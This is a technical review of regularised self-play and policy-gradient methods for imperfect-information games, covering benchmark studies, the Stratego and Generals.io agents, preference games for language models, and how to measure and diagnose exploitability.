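Many researchers had come to believe that games with hidden information needed specialised algorithms, and PPO appeared in papers mainly as a weak baseline. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that these baselines had been badly tuned. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, while Leduc poker, the usual test, has 936.

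"Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" compares seven algorithms. Three are generic policy gradient methods, namely PPO, its variant phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent, which is implemented as PPO with an added KL-divergence term. Neural Fictitious Self-Play trains best responses to an average of past policies. PSRO, a double-oracle method, keeps a growing collection of policies, solves the matrix game among them, and trains a best response to the solution. The other two are ESCHER, a deep form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and regularised Nash dynamics.

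For every algorithm in every game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three runs each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five settings ten more times each with fresh random seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The fresh runs matter because the best score among 50 settings is partly due to luck. Each run lasted ten million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

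The generic policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four algorithms outperformed them. Regularised Nash dynamics and Neural Fictitious Self-Play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability was 0.99 or more on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. The best tenth of its settings reached between 0.72 and 0.80, roughly the level of random play in the 2022 tests.

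These deep learners all remain far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their magnetic mirror descent code against the 2022 results, it reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Dark Hex. The best tabular solvers got below 0.001 in each of the four board games after 512 iterations. These games are small enough for tabular methods, whereas networks are worth using when a game is too large for a table.

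The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Four of the five games are closely related, only one algorithm represents each specialised family, and the algorithms were still improving when the runs ended. The researchers also tuned methods they expected to lose, and one researcher, Samuel Sokota, had helped invent magnetic mirror descent. They published every run so that others can check the tuning.

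### What the sweep shows about entropy

The entropy coefficient was one of the settings that varied. It took seven values from 0.00625 to 0.4, each twice the last. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven common software libraries are lower, ranging from 0 to 0.01.

This sweep is the most direct evidence in these studies on how much entropy to use, but it isn't a controlled experiment because other hyperparameters also changed from run to run. Each was drawn independently, so their effects should roughly cancel in the averages, but each value of the entropy coefficient appeared in only about 21 of the 150 policy-gradient configurations. The sweep shows that more entropy than usual helps, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO would do without entropy regularisation, because no run used a coefficient of zero.

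The PPO code rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, so these entropy coefficients are not in units of reward either. If the advantages had a standard deviation of 0.3 before rescaling, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like a temperature of 0.03. A coefficient that works well in this code can therefore be several times too large or too small in a program that doesn't rescale advantages.

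The sweep also helps explain why the two studies of PPO seem to contradict each other. RLlib's default entropy coefficient is 0, so the PPO that did so badly in 2022 was unregularised self-play with limited step sizes, and there is no theoretical reason to expect this to converge. In the 2025 study, every PPO setting that performed well had a substantial entropy bonus, which makes the algorithm nearly the same as magnetic mirror descent. Entropy is the most likely explanation for the gap, but this is not proven, because the studies also differed in other details, including how their programs handled illegal moves.

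### Superhuman play in Stratego and Generals.io

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Training Ataraxos cost under $8,000 in computing at 2025 prices and took 163 million games, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million and 5.5 billion games for DeepNash.

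Sokota and colleagues call the coordination between regularisation strength and update size the core innovation in their agent's training. In iteration $n$, the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the magnet policy is $0.05/n^{0.3}$. It fell to about 0.002 over the run of about 42,000 iterations. The learning rate stayed constant for about the first 2,300 iterations and then fell by a factor of 20. This follows the logic of magnetic mirror descent, in which the permitted step size shrinks with the temperature, although no theorem covers the network.

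Lowering the coefficient too slowly left the program weak. Lowering it too fast brought quick early gains, but then the policy became nearly deterministic, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Performance changed materially in three further runs without the annealing, but these runs test only the effect of the schedule, not the effect of including the penalty.

Ataraxos trains only on the quarter of moves whose advantages are largest in absolute value. In another ablation, the researchers trained it on all moves, and the policy became much more random and learnt less from each game. A likely reason is that in positions where the choice of move hardly matters, the payoff term is close to zero, so the magnet term mostly determines the weight updates. Because a network shares weights across positions, these updates can also make play more random where the choice does matter, which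 would not happen with a table.

Straka and colleagues used a simpler method for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Their agent learnt only from wins and losses in games against its current self. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Three schedules for the entropy coefficient and learning rate, each run once, gave similar strength. Regularising towards hand-written heuristics instead of the uniform policy brought no improvement. The agent is further evidence that entropy-regularised self-play can reach a high level, but every version had some regulariser, so the experiments don't show how well it would play without one.

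Both programs deploy a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations, rather than the last iterate. In Generals.io, the averaged network was stronger than the current one by an average of 65 points on the Elo scale used in chess, though the lead shrank to 32 points late in training. In Stratego, the averaged network was about as strong as the current one or stronger, and varied less between runs. Averaging weights doesn't generally average policies, but networks from a short stretch of training are similar enough that averaging their weights smooths out noise. This is a much smaller step than averaging over the whole of training, which the older theory requires.

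### Search as one more regularised update

Chess programs improve on their networks' choices by searching ahead before each move. Hidden information makes this risky even when the search is exact. In the earlier example of rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes for scissors, all replies have the same expected value, so a search can return "always rock", which loses every round to paper.

Adding entropy to the objective removes the tie. At $\tau = 0.1$, the QRE of this game plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. Against that policy, rock is worth 0.017, paper 0.010 and scissors −0.055. The QRE policy is the only logit response to those values, so a search that maximises the regularised objective returns a sound policy, against which an opponent can win at most 0.017 per round instead of 1. This is an instance of the theorem described earlier from *Abstracting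 Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

Search methods built on public information still have to keep track of every hidden possibility. A Texas hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands, which is manageable, but Stratego's $10^{33}$ arrangements are not. Ataraxos instead treats search as a single extra training update, for the current move only. A separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves from these guesses and averages the predicted results to get a value $\hat q(a)$ for each legal move. It then draws its move from

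$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \big[\pi_\theta(a)^{\beta}\,\rho(a)^{\tau}\,e^{\hat q(a)}\big]^{1/(\beta+\tau)},$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.002$. This is the closed form of magnetic mirror descent with $\eta = 1/\beta$. The temperature is almost exactly where the training schedule ended.

Sokota and colleagues changed the two penalties separately, so their experiment isolates the effect of a regulariser better than any other test of the deep-learning systems described here.

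| Search | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, network only | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Both penalties | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| No penalty towards the magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| No penalty towards the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The magnet penalty, the counterpart of the entropy term, appears to add 44 points, but the intervals overlap. The penalty for deviating from the network's policy matters far more. When it is removed, the program is 362 points weaker with search than with no search.

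The formula explains the collapse. At $\beta = 0$ the exponent is $1/0.002 = 500$, so a move that looks better by 0.01 gets about 150 times the odds, compared with about 1.6 times under both penalties. Without the second penalty, the program therefore plays close to a best response to the way its own network plays, and other opponents play differently.

### Regularising the reward or the policy

DeepNash puts its penalty in the reward and Ataraxos puts its move penalty in the policy update, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to compare their regularisers directly. *NashDreamer*, from September 2026, tests both approaches in the same games. Its main subject is a world model, a network that learns from real play to simulate the game, so that the agents can do much of their training in simulation. The model receives both players' actions, because otherwise it could not distinguish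 the rules from the opponent's habits.

In two larger games, the researchers estimated exploitability by training ten opponents for each seat against every finished policy. The figures, taken after 30,000 training batches, are lower bounds on the sum of both players' possible gains. The ranges are two standard deviations over ten runs.

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
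| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| The same with a world model | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| The same with a world model | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

Regularised Nash dynamics is clearly better in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, while magnetic mirror descent has lower averages in Battleship. The Goofspiel result qualifies that of Rudolph and colleagues, who tested five games and never found regularised Nash dynamics ahead. In Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent improved by only 0.01 over the last 10,000 batches. A fixed magnet and a constant temperature leave a permanent bias, which would be expected to cause such a plateau, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The two methods also differ in whether the reference moves and in how they reuse old data, and magnetic mirror descent ran with the same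 generic settings throughout.

The world model is another source of error. In Leduc poker with the default settings, it failed to learn the initial deal properly, and training on its simulated games produced worse policies than training on real ones. A regulariser can stabilise learning in the simulated game, but the equilibrium it leads to may not be an equilibrium of the real game.

### Language models in preference games

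Developers also use these games to train language models. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. The usual alternative gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. The reference policy $\rho$ is the model before this stage of training, and a KL penalty keeps the new model close to it. At equilibrium both copies have the same policy,

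$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to one drawn from $\pi$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the relative odds of two answers by at most a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$ that is 2.7, and at $\tau = 0.1$ about 22,000. Here the regularised equilibrium is usually the goal, because the reference carries the model's fluency and general knowledge, which the judge's preferences alone might not preserve.

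The judge is often another model that makes systematic errors, so its estimates are biased. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) bounds the error of mirror descent with biased estimates in risk-sensitive preference games. Longer training and smaller steps shrink the terms in the bound that come from random noise and the starting point, but a term proportional to the bias remains. The bound doesn't require the strong monotonicity that a KL penalty provides, so it doesn't measure what the penalty adds.

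## Checking whether training has stabilised

In single-agent training, the reward curve rises as the learner improves and flattens when it stops improving. In zero-sum self-play, the reward curve doesn't track improvement this way, because one player's reward can rise only while the other's falls. If one network plays both seats equally often, its average reward against itself is zero throughout training, whether it plays at random or at equilibrium.

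### Reward curves and win rates

Training two separate learners helps little. On the matching pennies loop from earlier, the average payoff stays within about 0.08 of zero, and its mean over each full loop is exactly zero, while exploitability stays at 0.40 or above.

If the value of the game is known, comparing it with the first player's average score in self-play gives a partial check. Rudolph and colleagues computed that the first player averages about 0.667 at equilibrium in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. If the first player averages 0.4 in self-play, the two policies are therefore not at equilibrium. An average of 0.667 doesn't prove that they are, since two bad policies can produce it by coincidence.

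Win rates against other programs depend on the choice of opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines can reward brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's flaws but are easy to exploit themselves. Strong opponents can also mislead, because an equilibrium player profits from some of its opponent's mistakes but doesn't look for them. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a simple policy-gradient agent in Leduc poker that lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium policy. Exact best responses to the agent would have won 2.39 per game, slightly more than best responses win against random play.

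Ratings have the same weakness. Sokota and colleagues add that Elo can overstate the margin between two players in Stratego, where good play is partly random. In 13-card Goofspiel, *NashDreamer* found no visible difference in head-to-head results between its world-model agents and the ordinary ones, although the world model had more than halved the estimated exploitability of regularised Nash dynamics.

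### Computing exploitability exactly

To compute exploitability, we fix one player's policy, find the other player's best response, swap the roles, and combine the two results. In the penalty game with $\gamma = 0.8$, suppose the keeper dives left 60% of the time at the penalty and 70% on the rebound, and the striker shoots left 60% of the time at the penalty and 50% on the rebound.

With the keeper's policy fixed, the striker faces a single-agent problem, which we can solve backwards from the rebound. On the rebound, shooting right scores 70% of the time, so a parried shot is worth $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. At the penalty, shooting left is worth $0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.4 = 0.736$ and shooting right is worth $0.4 \times 0.56 + 0.6 = 0.824$, so the best the striker can get is 0.824.

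With the striker's policy fixed, the rebound is worth 0.5 wherever the keeper dives, so a parried shot is worth 0.4. Diving left at the penalty concedes $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64$ and diving right concedes 0.76, so the keeper's best response is to dive left. The exploitability is therefore $0.824 - 0.64 = 0.184$, calculated without using the equilibrium or the value of the game.

Hidden information makes a best response harder to compute, because the responder must act the same way in all positions it can't tell apart. The calculation must weight each of these positions by the probability that chance and the fixed policy lead to it. It still needs only one backward pass, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out, whereas finding an equilibrium takes many.

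Best responses are hard to calculate in large games. The four board games that Rudolph and colleagues studied have between 19 and 29 billion states each. Their program groups these states into sequences of each player's own moves, which is about 1,000 times more compact, and generates the payoffs as it needs them instead of storing them. On a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory, a best-response calculation took 27 seconds in the two versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 47 seconds in the two versions of Dark Hex. The routine in OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all four.

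This code is easy to get slightly wrong, so it helps to test it on a game with a known answer. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) used Kuhn poker, where uniformly random play has an exploitability of 11/24 and the first player's equilibrium value is −1/18 of a chip per hand. The 11/24 follows the convention of halving the sum of the two players' gains, which is 11/12.

### Training a best responder

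Timbers and colleagues call computing an exact best response barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$. For games this large, researchers freeze the policy and train a reinforcement learner against it. Apart from sampling error, the learner's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect responder would win. Low winnings can mean that the policy is hard to exploit or that the learner is weak.

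Timbers and colleagues used a responder that combined a neural network with search. They measured how far its estimate of exploitability fell below the exact value, using policies for which they could calculate that value. Their exploitability figures are the sum of both players' gains.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exact | Trained responder | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
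| Leduc poker | Policy gradient | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Policy gradient | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Simplified hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| Simplified hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

An older poker-specific method found 99% of the exploitability of a policy that always calls, but only 65% of the exploitability of a random policy. Running different kinds of responders and keeping the highest result is therefore safer.

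All the policies in this table are very weak, so the table is little evidence of how well a responder measures a strong policy. The recent large studies don't show this either. *NashDreamer* computed exact exploitability in three smaller games but trained responders only in two larger ones, so the two measures can't be compared on the same game. Rudolph and colleagues' check of their magnetic mirror descent code matched the 2022 results, but this shows only that two approximations agree, not that either is close to the exact figure.

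*NashDreamer* offers indirect evidence that the estimates become less reliable as policies improve. The researchers trained ten responders per seat and kept the best. Averaging the ten instead lowers the Goofspiel estimate from 0.73 to 0.68 for magnetic mirror descent, but from 0.17 to 0.09 for the least exploitable method. Almost any responder finds most of the gain against a weak policy, while the result against a strong one depends heavily on luck and training time.

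The researchers also checked for responders that earned less than the frozen policy earns against itself, a sure sign of too little training. With the best of ten, no result failed this check. With the average, the least exploitable method failed it in two of ten training runs. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a responder can beat the frozen policy slightly and still miss most of the possible gain. A stronger check is to double the responder's training and see whether the estimate rises.

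Sampling noise also matters more near equilibrium. If each game is worth between −1 and 1, the standard error after 100,000 games can be as large as 0.003. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good responders then inflates the result by about 0.005. Testing the chosen responder in new games removes this bias. Distinguishing a gain of 0.001 from zero can take about four million games.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains agents to exploit weak poker players, reports the agents' winnings as a fraction of the exact best-response value. Measuring this fraction in a small game would show how far to trust a responder before using it in a large one. Bounding exploitability from above also requires a proof that no better response exists. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) shows that if the two best-response values are certified to within $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, the error in exploitability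 is at most $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. Testing against a pool of known opponents gives no such guarantee, because the best response may lie outside the pool.

### The regularised gap and the original gap

An entropy-regularised learner has one exploitability in the original game and another in the regularised game. The steps for computing the second are the same, except that the reward includes the entropy terms and the log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. In a matrix game, the formula for a single player's loss gives

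$$\text{Gap}_\tau(\mu,\nu) = \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \mu^\dagger) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \nu^\dagger),$$

where $\mu^\dagger$ and $\nu^\dagger$ are the logit responses to the other player's current policy.

The regularised gap is zero at the QRE, and the original gap is zero at the Nash equilibrium. In the lopsided game at $\tau = 1$, the QRE has an original gap of 0.195, and the Nash equilibrium has a regularised gap of 0.040. The regularised gap therefore shows whether the learner has reached its target, and the original gap shows whether that target is good enough.

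With a fixed temperature and a fixed reference policy, the regularised gap should fall to zero, while the original gap usually levels off at a floor that depends on $\tau$. A stalled learner also produces a flat curve. Lowering the temperature and continuing to train shows whether the learner has reached the floor or stalled. In the invented readings below, each learner trains at $\tau = 0.10$ until its original gap stops falling, then continues at $\tau = 0.05$. Learners A and B also reduce their step size, but learner C does not.

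| Learner | $\tau$ | Regularised gap | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.05 | Swings between 0.02 and 0.15 | Swings between 0.05 and 0.17 |

Learner A had reached its floor, and lowering the temperature moved that floor. Learner B had stalled well short of its target, so the problem is not the temperature but perhaps noisy payoff estimates or too small a network. Learner C had converged at the first temperature, but its step size is too large for the second.

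Halving the temperature does not necessarily halve the floor. In the lopsided game, going from $\tau = 1$ to 0.5 lowers the floor by less than a third, and matching pennies has no floor. The second run also takes longer, with magnetic mirror descent needing up to four times as many iterations. If the training code rescales advantages, using the entropy coefficient directly in the formula gives the wrong regularised gap.

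This test could determine why magnetic mirror descent stopped improving in Goofspiel in the *NashDreamer* experiments, which kept the coefficient at 0.2 throughout. The test doesn't suit methods that move the reference policy. Their regularised gap can be close to zero in every round while play is still far from a Nash equilibrium, so the original gap is the measure to use for them.

It is worth checking that the exploitability curve is flat before looking for a floor, because a slow decline is easy to mistake for a plateau. If exploitability falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, it drops by 29% when training time doubles but by less than 5% when training time increases by a tenth. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* took its last three readings after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 updates, and counted a run as stuck only if all three were at least 0.02 and differed by no more than 0.005. None of its eight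 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation met these criteria, and average exploitability fell from 0.016 after 256 updates to 0.004 after 4,096.

### Signs of failure and their remedies

Circling shows up in games against old checkpoints. Suppose play in matching pennies has returned to the point where the maximiser plays heads 70% of the time and the minimiser 50%. The maximiser wins 58% of rounds against the minimiser from a quarter of a cycle ago, 50% against the one from half a cycle ago, 42% against the one from three quarters of a cycle ago, and 50% against the one from a full cycle ago. A player near equilibrium would not lose noticeably to any of them. Checkpoints exactly half a cycle apart would give only the 50% results here, so uneven spacing is better.

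If the learner has no entropy term, the remedy is to add one or switch to an optimistic update. If it already has one, raising the temperature or reducing the step size should help. The remedy has worked if each peak in exploitability is lower than the last.

A step size that is too large for the temperature often causes trouble only late in an annealed run, when play that had been converging starts to oscillate. One test is to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the oscillations, starting at that checkpoint's temperature with half the step size. If the step size was the cause, the regularised gap should keep falling past the point where the oscillations began. Noisy gradients can look similar, but quadrupling the batch size roughly halves fluctuations due to noise and leaves a true cycle about the same size.

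Entropy collapse occurs when the policy becomes nearly deterministic before it is good, as happened with Ataraxos when its regularisation fell too quickly. Entropy drops sharply while exploitability stays high. Low entropy alone does not prove that training has failed, since a good strategy can be deterministic. For example, Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy for ordinary 3 × 3 Dark Hex with which the first player always wins.

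After a policy collapses, the learner rarely tries the actions it has abandoned, so raising the temperature may take a long time to work. It is usually safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse and lower the temperature more slowly. A freshly trained responder should then win less against the new policy than it did against the collapsed one.

Too high a temperature has the opposite symptoms and is easy to miss because training looks stable. Entropy stays close to its maximum, the regularised gap is near zero, and old checkpoints draw with each other. Only the original gap shows the problem, as in the lopsided game at $\tau = 10$. Lowering the temperature while using a smaller step, or moving the reference policy, should reduce the original gap.

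When one player learns much faster than the other, the two halves of the gap differ. Suppose the minimiser in matching pennies learns slowly and shows heads 48% of the time, while the maximiser has already adapted and always shows tails. The maximiser cannot gain by deviating, but the minimiser could gain 1.04 by always showing heads, so the fast player's policy is the exploitable one. The average payoff is nevertheless only 0.04, close to the value of the game.

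If one player learns faster than the other, the obvious remedy is to give both the same step size and number of updates. Both halves of the gap should then fall together. The entropy term can also make the halves unequal, as it does at the QRE of the lopsided game. The regularised gap distinguishes the two causes, because it is zero at the QRE, where neither player can gain in the regularised game. Some methods need the players to learn at different speeds for their guarantees to hold. With these methods, the trainer can run training twice, swapping the roles, and keep the slow player's policy from each run.

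### Strong agents that lost to a trained adversary

An agent can play at a superhuman level and still lose to an opponent trained specifically against it. The best-known case is KataGo, a Go program that learnt by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversaries won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts learnt to do the same without a computer's help.

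*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Testing a repaired agent therefore requires training a new adversary against it, because the failure of an old attack shows only that the weakness it exploited is gone.

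Go has no hidden information, and KataGo doesn't use the regularised methods described here, so these results don't show how exploitable such methods are. They also show a limit of exploitability as a measure. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, and they suggest also recording how much training the responder needs before it wins.

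*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a PPO exploiter eventually won more than half its games against policies from every two-player self-play method tested. It concludes that none of these policies came close to a Nash equilibrium, but whether that follows depends on how far above one half the win rates were.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a more informative test of Solly, a Liar's Poker program that uses regularised Nash dynamics. The researchers trained separate responders for each seat against a series of checkpoints. The responders earned about 1.0 per round against an early checkpoint, taken after 10,000 steps. If responders given the same amount of training earn less against later checkpoints, Solly is getting harder for that kind of learner to exploit, though a better responder might still do well.

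The strongest evidence for the two superhuman programs from the previous section comes from their game results rather than from tests against trained adversaries. Straka and colleagues call their Generals.io agent superhuman because of its league standings, recomputed ratings and head-to-head records. Sokota and colleagues came closer to an adversarial test, since they paid Pim Niemeijer $100 for each win against Ataraxos and $50 for each draw. But he played only 20 games, far fewer than a trained responder would. These records show that both agents are very strong, but not how much a dedicated adversary could win against them.

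### What a paper should report

A paper that claims stable training should report at least the following:

- The exploitability of the policy that will actually play, including any weight averaging or search, with each player's gain listed separately and a note on whether the total is a sum or half of one.
- Readings at checkpoints that double in training time, with a separate curve for every run. Averaging several runs that circle out of step with each other can produce a flat line.
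- The regularised gap next to the original one or, if that is too expensive, one more run at half the temperature.
- The schedules for temperature and step size, the reference policy, and whether the code rescales advantages.
- Policy entropy over time and results against old checkpoints.
- For a trained responder, its algorithm, training budget and number of runs, whether the figure is their maximum or their mean, the number of evaluation games, the result with twice the budget, and the share of exact exploitability it finds in a smaller game.
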